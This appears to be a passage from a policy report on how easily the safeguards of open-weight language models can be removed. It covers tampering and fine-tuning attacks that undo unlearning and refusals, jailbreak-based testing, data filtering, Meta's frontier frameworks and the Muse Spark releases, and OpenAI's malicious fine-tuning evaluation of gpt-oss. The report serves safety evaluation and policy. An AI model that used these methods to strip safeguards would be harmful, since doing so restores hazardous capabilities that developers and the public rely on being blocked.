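A developer who tests a model only with prompts might miss these weaknesses. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompt-based tests with tampering. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent. The last column gives a score out of ten on MT-Bench, which tests longer written answers and also shows whether the model can still write fluently.

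| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
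| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

The difference between prompt attacks and tampering attacks is clearest with representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A developer who had tested only with prompts would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues report that they could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

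TAR's model could barely write, which undermines TAR as a seeming exception, since a safeguard that ruins the model is easy to build but useless. The 36% may also partly reflect the attacks that Che and colleagues chose, because Qi and colleagues got more than 60% from a published TAR model.

Tampering tests are useful for hosted models too, because nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually recovered at least as much suppressed capability as the best prompts did, so the attacks give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve.

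The standard of testing was still poor in 2026. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of nine tampering attacks, describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It compares its own defence, BECON, with RepNoise by a harmfulness score after fine-tuning, where lower is better. In one test, RepNoise scored 15.7 with the first random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), then 44.4 and 36.9 with two others, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise did better than BECON only with the first seed, which the paper used for its main results.

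Some defences built to survive fine-tuning can also be broken without it. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, two simple attacks that need very little computing power raised the rate of harmful answers from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well data filtering withstands fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared those trained on filtered text with those trained on unfiltered text.

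Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms that appear often in hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms, over 91% of the total, are kept. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classifies each remaining document as either really about the hazardous subject or just sharing some vocabulary with it. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version of the experiment skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search flagged, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

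A model can score 46% on the usual multiple-choice biology test by always choosing the longest answer. To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, reading or common-sense reasoning.

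The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtering remained effective throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing biology either, though it quickly eroded circuit breaking. RMU, RepNoise and TAR failed this check, and the filtered models' success on it is the best evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out instead of hiding it.

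Filtering did fail when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology to make relearning harder, but this often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

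Resistance to an attack using 305 million tokens is modest in computing terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so resisting it falls well short of making removal as hard as building the model again. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

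They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP project reportedly spent over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, which are relatively harmless substitutes for truly hazardous material. An attacker might struggle to assemble hazardous material of similar quality without expert help. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and once somebody shares a suitable dataset, or a model already trained on it, others no longer need to make their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome.

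Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It has worked for broad areas of science, where a model needs precise facts that come from a small share of its training documents. It has done little to stop toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has been less successful for narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

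### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

Filters miss some relevant text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to counteract what the model learns from it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This crude form of unlearning tends to damage a finished model, but it did little harm to general ability when spread through training.

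One experiment measured how much medical text a recipient would need to fine-tune a model until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. With document filtering alone, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 100,000 tokens. Adding RMU raised this to 150,000. Filtering individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, an approach from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), raised it to 230,000. DETER raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much as document filtering alone.

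Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens of training, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. The two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measure when a model can predict medical prose as well as before, and *Deep Ignorance* measures when it can answer questions on specific facts. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it knows much medicine. The subjects, models and training data also differ. Still, a developer who quotes the 305 million figure should explain what the model still could not do after that training.

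DETER was harder to overcome in larger models, but filtering alone was not. Between the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, and the largest, about nine times its size, the fine-tuning needed to overcome DETER rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million tokens. For filtering alone, it fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. Results from four small models cannot establish whether this trend holds for frontier models, but they give some support to Casper and colleagues' worry that larger models which learn more from each example may need more thorough filtering.

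The largest model in these studies to show lasting resistance to fine-tuning is therefore the 6.9-billion-parameter one from *Deep Ignorance*. TAR's 8-billion-parameter model was slightly larger, but its protection failed in the retests. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* model. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or to compete with others of the same size, and they tested only biology. In 2025 they noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said exactly what they removed or how well it worked, so outsiders can't use those companies' models to fill these gaps in the evidence.

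### A safeguard or just a weaker model?

One could reasonably describe a model trained on filtered data as less capable in one subject, rather than as having a safeguard. Nobody would say that a small model too weak to explain virology has a virology safeguard, and a large model trained without any virology texts is in much the same position.

For a release threshold, where the effect of filtering enters the calculation matters more than what filtering is called. The invented developer from earlier had a limit of 20 test tasks, and its model completed 45 with its safeguards removed. If the developer trains the model again without the hazardous documents, and the new version completes 15 with its refusals removed, the model passes even under the stripped-weights rule. But the score of 15 already includes the benefit of filtering, so the developer should not also list filtering as a safeguard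 and lower the score again.

The distinction between a missing ability and a hidden one matters even more when developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable. Developers sometimes base this argument on the model's inability to do the dangerous thing. That suits open weights because it doesn't depend on recipients leaving safeguards in place. A low test score isn't enough evidence, since the RMU and TAR models also scored low. The developer also has to show that the ability stays missing after serious attempts to restore it, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that their attacks set only a lower limit on what a better attacker could recover.

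A tester should also fine-tune a filtered model on relevant material and let it consult documents, because stripping its safeguards alone would not reveal its whole risk. If the hypothetical model then manages 30 tasks, the tester should compare that number with the threshold. This test is close to the stricter standard that Tse and colleagues propose, and filtering makes it more necessary.

How much the failure with supplied documents counts against filtering depends on how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person usually can too, so the model may add little. This is more convincing for isolated facts than for a long project. Someone who couldn't follow a stack of technical papers would still gain from a model that could read them, connect them and answer questions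 about them, even if the model had known nothing about the subject beforehand.

Filtering also deprives legitimate users of some useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't separate its users in this way. A vaccine researcher can give the model the relevant papers, but so can anyone else who has the weights.

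## How did Meta and other Western developers credit removable safeguards?

Meta's written rules let safeguards lower a model's assessed risk, whether Meta hosts the model or publishes the weights. The 2025 rules did not specify whether testers should remove the safeguards first. In April 2026, Meta revised the rules to tell testers to do so, and to train the model further if Meta might publish its weights. How Meta has applied these rules is less clear. When it released its most capable open-weight model in October 2026, it cited extra safety training but didn't say which version of the model it had compared with the risk threshold.

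### The safeguards in Llama, Gemma and other releases

Meta's Llama releases relied on two removable safeguards: refusal training in the chat versions and the safeguard model Llama Guard. Meta also wrote responsible-use guides for companies building on Llama.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' protections against fine-tuning when Llama 4 Maverick was Meta's leading model. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Llama 4, Google's Gemma family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, xAI's Grok 1 or the three Chinese developers' open-weight models. Of the five American companies compared, only Meta had published the weights of its frontier model.

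Google treats its hosted and open models differently. Customers can fine-tune several Gemini models through Google's cloud service, which the institute noted has safety mitigations in place. Someone can fine-tune Gemma, an open model, on their own machine without using that service.

The institute's comparison covers the protections in the models, not how each developer reasoned about them. A company might publish a model with ordinary refusals because it had already judged the model safe without them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for example, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. But the comparison does show that none of these developers could have justified crediting refusals by claiming that tamper-resistant training protected the refusals.

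### Meta's framework of 2025

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, in line with the commitments it had signed in Seoul. The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome Meta wrote threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker might bring it about, and it sorted models into three levels by how much they would help:

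- A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift, meaning extra help towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it.
- A high-risk model gives significant uplift but would not enable the whole scenario. Meta does not release it, restricts access to a core research team, and adds mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate.
- A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so that the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta cannot mitigate this in the proposed deployment. Meta stops development.

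Meta's rule is based on residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, and sets the threshold between moderate and high. Reviewers assess this risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more mitigations.

Meta said that its assessment considers whether the planned release is internal, limited or full, and that its evaluations account for how someone might enhance the model's capabilities after release. Testers prepare a version of the model that reflects the tools and scaffolding available to an attacker. Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it plan, run programs and work through long tasks. Testers may also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get the necessary computing power, materials or laboratory.

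Meta didn't explicitly tell testers to fine-tune the refusals away. A careful tester could take the text to include this, since it is an obvious way to enhance a model for a harmful purpose, but a tester who added good tools to a model with its refusals intact would also have complied.

In its framework, Meta promised to test the mitigations on models it was not considering for external release, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and other attacks. It made no such promise for models it meant to publish, even though their safeguards would face far more attackers. The omission may just be poor drafting, and Meta corrected it in 2026.

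### Which of the listed mitigations survive a weight release?

In 2025, Meta gave four examples of its mitigations: fine-tuning, misuse filtering with response protocols, sanctions screening with geogating (blocking users by location), and staged release. The list applies to every kind of release, but most of it was clearly written for hosted models.

Fine-tuning here means safety training, which a recipient can reverse with more fine-tuning. Meta's definition of a full release makes this problem worse because it covers "pre-trained and/or fine-tuned versions". A pre-trained version is normally the model before it is trained to refuse requests, so a recipient doesn't need to reverse any safety training.

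Misuse filtering works only while the recipient runs the filter. Response protocols require someone to notice the misuse and stop it, and Meta can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer. It could still warn potential victims or remove files from its own pages.

Meta can screen people by identity or country on its own download page. That may stop someone on a sanctions list from downloading the weights from Meta, but it won't stop them from getting a copy that somebody else has posted.

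Staged release is the most durable of the four. Meta described its purpose as preparing "the external ecosystem". If software companies get a model some weeks before the public and use it to find and repair flaws in their products, people who later download the weights cannot undo those repairs by modifying the model. Its value depends on the danger, since a few weeks may be enough to repair a browser but not to prepare a country for a new biological weapon.

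The list in Meta's 2025 framework leaves out data filtering, which has held up better under fine-tuning than any safeguard added after training. Meta offered the listed measures only as examples, so it may have filtered data anyway. Still, few if any of those measures seem able to lower an open-weight model from high to moderate risk when an attacker is willing to fine-tune it.

### Did the framework imply that Meta would withhold dangerous weights?

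When Meta's framework appeared, some critics took it to mean mostly that Meta would not publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that if it offered such a model to outsiders, it would do so through an API with reasonable protection against jailbreaks. The text partly supports this reading. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model externally, and the mitigations that might make one acceptable mostly work only when the model is hosted.

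Meta never stated the conclusion itself. It wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", and it listed fine-tuning first among its mitigations without distinguishing between forms of release. An executive who wanted to publish a high-risk model could have argued that refusal training had reduced its risk to moderate, and the framework would not have ruled that out. Meta's rules imply the critics' reading if one accepts the evidence on how easily refusals can be removed, but a developer that rejected or ignored that evidence could reach the opposite result from the same rules.

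The same critics saw two other ways Meta could get around the limits. It could avoid the critical level by narrowing the proposed deployment until the risk became manageable, or by applying mitigations so heavy that the model lost much of its use. The first option matters less for open weights, because publishing them is about the broadest deployment possible.

They also object to the baseline. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who use the new model and people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. If an equally dangerous model is already available, the new one may show little uplift. This comparison measures marginal risk, and it can lower a model's rating before anyone has credited a safeguard.

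### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026. According to its change log, the measure for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for a critical one changed from stopping work to developing with mitigations.

The change to the high level is smaller than those labels suggest. The 2025 rules already called for mitigations to bring a high-risk model down to moderate, and presumably Meta could have released it after that. Under the new rules, a model keeps the level that testers give it before mitigation, but the rules explicitly allow Meta to deploy it if mitigations reduce its risk to that of a moderate model. Meta also made the high level easier to reach, so more models may receive that rating. A model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat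 scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

The instructions for testers changed much more. Meta now says its assessments typically use a version without safety mitigations, and testers may train a "helpful-only" copy that refuses nothing. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, testers will also train the model on the relevant subject to find the upper limit of its abilities. This goes beyond the stripped-weights rule and is close to the worst-case standard that Tse and colleagues propose.

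Meta's cybersecurity tests show how one model can receive two ratings. Testers begin with simple hacking challenges, giving the model ten attempts at each and counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model is rated moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category. This test is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt on each challenge would solve about 75% of them if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Testers give the model tools and scaffolding, and they also fine-tune it if its weights will be open or customers can fine-tune it. A model that scores 70% with tools and 80% after fine-tuning would therefore be rated moderate or lower as a hosted service but provisionally high for an open release. Meta would then have to hold back the weights until it had run harder and more realistic tests.

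Meta also now tests how robust the mitigations are for both open and closed models, against the kinds of attackers each form of release would face. For a closed model, these are people with API access and the best known jailbreaks. For open weights, Meta would "additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".

If Meta followed that sentence strictly, it would give refusal training almost no credit in an open release. In the earlier invented example, the developer's limit is 20 hazardous tasks, and its model completes 45 with its refusals removed, 12 with them in place and 3 with a filter as well. Testers then raise the first figure to 50 by training the model on biology. The hosted service can still pass at 3, as long as the filter withstands jailbreaks. The open-weight version fails, because an attacker who keeps training it gets 50 whatever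 the developer did beforehand.

Meta's 2026 text is vaguer than the 2025 version only on monitoring after release. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that it needed better ways to monitor open-source models after release, and listed this as a problem for future research. The corresponding line in 2026 mentions monitoring models after deployment but no longer mentions open ones. Meta promises to watch for malicious cyber use "across our products", which excludes copies that run elsewhere. It also promises to keep checking whether its mitigations work. For downloaded weights, it could study the modified copies that people share and the attacks that researchers publish, but it could not fix any weaknesses it found in copies people already had.

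The 2026 text also drops the statement that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly. It describes sharing weights as beneficial when doing so is consistent with the framework. It requires Meta to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release, because the move can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

### Refusal scores as a release criterion

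The problem with the 2026 framework is in its section on chemical and biological weapons, where Meta describes the evidence that would justify deploying a model above the moderate level. Meta asks for reliable refusal on benchmark questions, including under typical attacks. It gives the example of BioTIER, a test of refusals on biological weapons, on which the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against all the attacks in a typical portfolio.

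Nothing in this passage limits it to hosted models. An open-weight model's result would therefore depend on whether the portfolio of attacks includes fine-tuning. In the safety-gap tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, fine-tuning cut Llama 3.1 405B's refusal rate on biology requests from 97% to 20%. Those requests are not the BioTIER questions, and the scores may not carry over. But a model that behaved similarly on BioTIER would pass the 80% threshold, and it would fail the 40% threshold if testers counted fine-tuning as an attack. If they tried only prompts, it might pass both.

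Meta's general rule about attackers who keep training the model suggests that fine-tuning should count. Meta also says that it may raise the bar where the form of release increases the risk. A reader of the whole document could reasonably conclude that refusals would not be enough to qualify a high-risk model for open-weight release. But the only numbers Meta gives for this decision are refusal rates, and it doesn't say that testers must measure them after fine-tuning.

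Even the lower mark is hard to defend for open weights. A model that refuses 40% of the time under attack gives unsafe answers up to 60% of the time, and a person running it at home can ask again after a refusal.

### Muse Spark, hosted and open

Muse Spark was the first model that Meta assessed under the new framework. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it had evaluated the model before and after applying protections. It described training-data filtering, safety training, product guardrails and automated monitoring of live traffic. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

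That is a conventional use of the residual-risk rule for a hosted model. If Meta published the same weights, only the data filtering would have a good chance of remaining effective, and even that isn't certain. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, tested filtering in open-weight protein models, which are small specialised models trained on biological data. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

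Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), on the next version, gives the clearest example of Meta crediting safeguards. For both cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, testers could not rule out that the model reached the high level without mitigations. Meta then credited several layers of mitigation with reducing the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis. In the earlier notation, S may have been above T, and C brought the result below it. Meta introduced this version through its API, where it could control some of those layers.

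Meta returned to open weights the following month with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, launched alongside a long essay by Mark Zuckerberg (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). The larger test of Meta's rules came in October with Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights raise considerations of their own and says that the model has "additional safety post-training for that reason". Post-training is the training that follows the main stage, so this safeguard is in the weights and further training might remove it.

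Meta added that the model met the thresholds for release under its newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement does not say whether Meta applied the thresholds to the model as published, a version without refusals, or one that testers had trained to be more dangerous. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It therefore published the weights before the full report, though the April framework had promised such reports only "in a timely manner".

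The model could have met the thresholds in two ways. It may have stayed below the high level even after testers removed its safeguards and trained it further. In that case, the additional safety training was a useful extra, and Meta's decision would satisfy the stripped-weights rule. Or the model may have reached the high level without its safeguards, and Meta relied on the additional safety training to bring it below that level. Then a recipient could undo the training that had justified the release.

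The July finding makes the second possibility worth taking seriously, since a closely related model may have been high without mitigations. It doesn't settle the question, because "cannot rule out" is a cautious phrase and further tests may have given Meta more confidence. The open version may also have less knowledge of hazardous subjects, or the newer framework may set different thresholds. Meta says its results show strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured, but good results with the safeguards in place are compatible with either explanation.

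The answer matters more because of how Meta released the model. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, so people won't need a data centre to run a copy with its safeguards removed. In its announcement, Meta also points developers to software for tuning the model further. Offering such software with open weights is normal and useful, but it means Meta expected people to do the kind of training that can weaken refusals.

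### Meta's argument that openness improves risk assessment

Both frameworks contain an argument for publishing weights that is unrelated to safeguards. Meta says that openness lets people see how a model works and lets the wider community test its capabilities independently. Over time, this should improve the methods everyone uses to assess risk.

Much of the evidence on removable safeguards comes from outside researchers who downloaded Meta's Llama models. They could have done some of this work through a fine-tuning API, but they could hardly have altered a model's weights directly or examined its internal calculations without the files.

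As a reason to release a particular model, though, the argument has a timing problem, because outsiders test the model after its weights are public, when Meta can apply their findings only to its next model. That limit is reasonable to accept if the model would be safe even without its safeguards, but if its safety depends on its refusals, outside tests might reveal a serious mistake that nobody could correct. Meta could get some of the benefit before release by giving independent testers the weights confidentially, and its frameworks already provide for outside experts to take part "where appropriate".

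The research that Meta's openness made possible also weakens the case for counting refusals as a safeguard. By April 2026, Meta's own rules took into account attackers who remove refusals through further training. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta did not report what happened when testers tried to do this.

| Meta document | Form of release | Version tested | Credit for removable safeguards |
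|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | All | Adapted to an attacker's likely tools; removal of refusals not mentioned | Allowed, with no separate rule for open weights |
| Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | All | Typically without mitigations; with extra training if Meta may publish the weights | Allowed if the safeguards withstand realistic attacks, including further training for open weights |
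| Muse Spark report, April 2026 | Hosted, in Meta AI | Before and after safeguards | Yes, including safeguards in the product |
| Muse Spark 1.1 report, July 2026 | Hosted, through an API | Without mitigations for the initial rating | Yes, from possibly high to moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open announcement, October 2026 | Open weights | Not stated | Additional safety training cited; effect on the rating not stated |

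## What happened when developers tested their models with the safeguards trained away?

Two American developers have published conclusions from the kind of test that Meta's 2026 rules call for. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, which also sells a fine-tuning service, tested its Inkling models in July 2026. Neither company relied on refusals or filters to justify publishing the weights. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below the company's threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. Both companies also argued that their models added little to what other open-weight models already offered, which is harder to assess.

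### Why OpenAI expected someone to fine-tune gpt-oss

gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI concentrated its tests on the larger one. Before gpt-oss, developers had typically estimated the harm from an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI's researchers object in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that this describes only the model as published, while a determined attacker would modify it first. As the company put it in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it would have no chance to add protections or revoke access afterwards.

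The researchers considered that an attacker might train away the model's refusals, or go further and train the model to be better at something dangerous. They pointed out that the second kind of training could happen without bad intent, because a laboratory or security company might want the same skills for its ordinary work.

Their imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of between $1 million and $10 million, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is generous, since training the larger gpt-oss took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $6 million at the $3 per hour assumed earlier for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker could spend about as much on modifying the model as OpenAI spent on computing for the training run. This comparison leaves out what OpenAI spent on staff,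 data and earlier experiments. The researchers also used OpenAI's in-house training system, which an outsider wouldn't have.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, because it was far from the High level in that category and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

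### The biology test

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and continued its training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One version lost only its refusals, declining almost no unsafe prompts while keeping its general abilities. They also trained the full biology version to use a web browser, since earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests. They gave it specialist biology material too, some of which targeted finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, the skill in which early versions trailed human experts most.

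They used four main tests:

- Long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, which a grading model marked against detailed rubrics.
- Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, meaning things that people learn in a laboratory and seldom write down.
- ProtocolQA, which describes what went wrong in a common published procedure and asks how to fix it.
- TroubleshootingBench, a similar test that OpenAI built for the study from 52 unpublished procedures, so that models could not have seen the answers.

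For comparison, the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss did after malicious fine-tuning.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
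| Long-form questions | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On the long-form questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model was harmless, even though the same weights could beat the experts. The other three tests mostly contain innocent questions, which the released version already answered. Most of the overall gain in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

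SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Some margins were narrow. OpenAI tested the final release version of gpt-oss for its model card, and o3 scored slightly higher on tacit knowledge too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts the difference at 1.2 percentage points, with the best models less than five points below the human experts.

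OpenAI had tried one measure that a recipient of gpt-oss could not simply switch off. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so OpenAI had little reason to claim that the reduction had made the model safer. The researchers also saw a hopeful sign that an attacker may gain little by training the model on the missing biology data.

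### The cybersecurity test

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must combine several steps.

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's performance on cybersecurity tests. Its scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in the model card the fine-tuned version scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of the five cyber ranges unaided. The researchers tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's performance, and none added more than four points.

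They also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before the last one.

The same method did much more in biology than in cybersecurity, in part because gpt-oss never refused a question in the cyber tests, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. The model also did not use the available browser in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach, and it had already had extensive training in that sort of work. Malicious fine-tuning can expose an ability that refusals hide, but a short course of extra training may not be enough to teach the model a new one.

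### From test scores to a release decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. This conclusion depended largely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, so it should be below High too.

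OpenAI found that gpt-oss's risk after malicious fine-tuning was still below the threshold defined earlier. This comparison gives no credit for removable safeguards, because the testers had already trained the refusals away. On OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss would pass under both the stripped-weights rule and the stricter worst-case standard from the first section.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where T lies. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and reviewed the study's methods, asked OpenAI for clear criteria and a justification for them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Since this process includes safeguards, OpenAI could count them in another case, though its published reasoning on gpt-oss doesn't. OpenAI later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds"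 for biology, but did not share them.

This matters because o3 was close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. That count depends on which baseline is used. On the tacit knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. If a model reaches High once it outperforms the experts, that test could therefore give either result.

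One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. In response to reviewers, OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, where o3 and gpt-oss again fell short of the experts, which gives some independent support for the ProtocolQA result.

Some people who supported the release thought it plausible that models at this level already met the definition of High. The tests consist of written questions, but the definition is about what a novice could accomplish. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written test can't measure, so high scores could also exaggerate the danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a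 system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The comparison of gpt-oss with o3 is solid evidence about relative ability but weaker evidence about absolute risk.

### What the outside reviewers checked

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

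- check that ProtocolQA gave reliable results;
- fine-tune on material closer to that test;
- show how scores changed with more computing at test time;
- state what resources it assumed an attacker would have;
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures of ability;
- publish clear criteria for High.

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented the first five and partly addressed the last.

OpenAI kept the review narrow, accepting only recommendations about measuring catastrophic risks that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The preliminary results and transcripts METR first received came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier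 draft at OpenAI's request.

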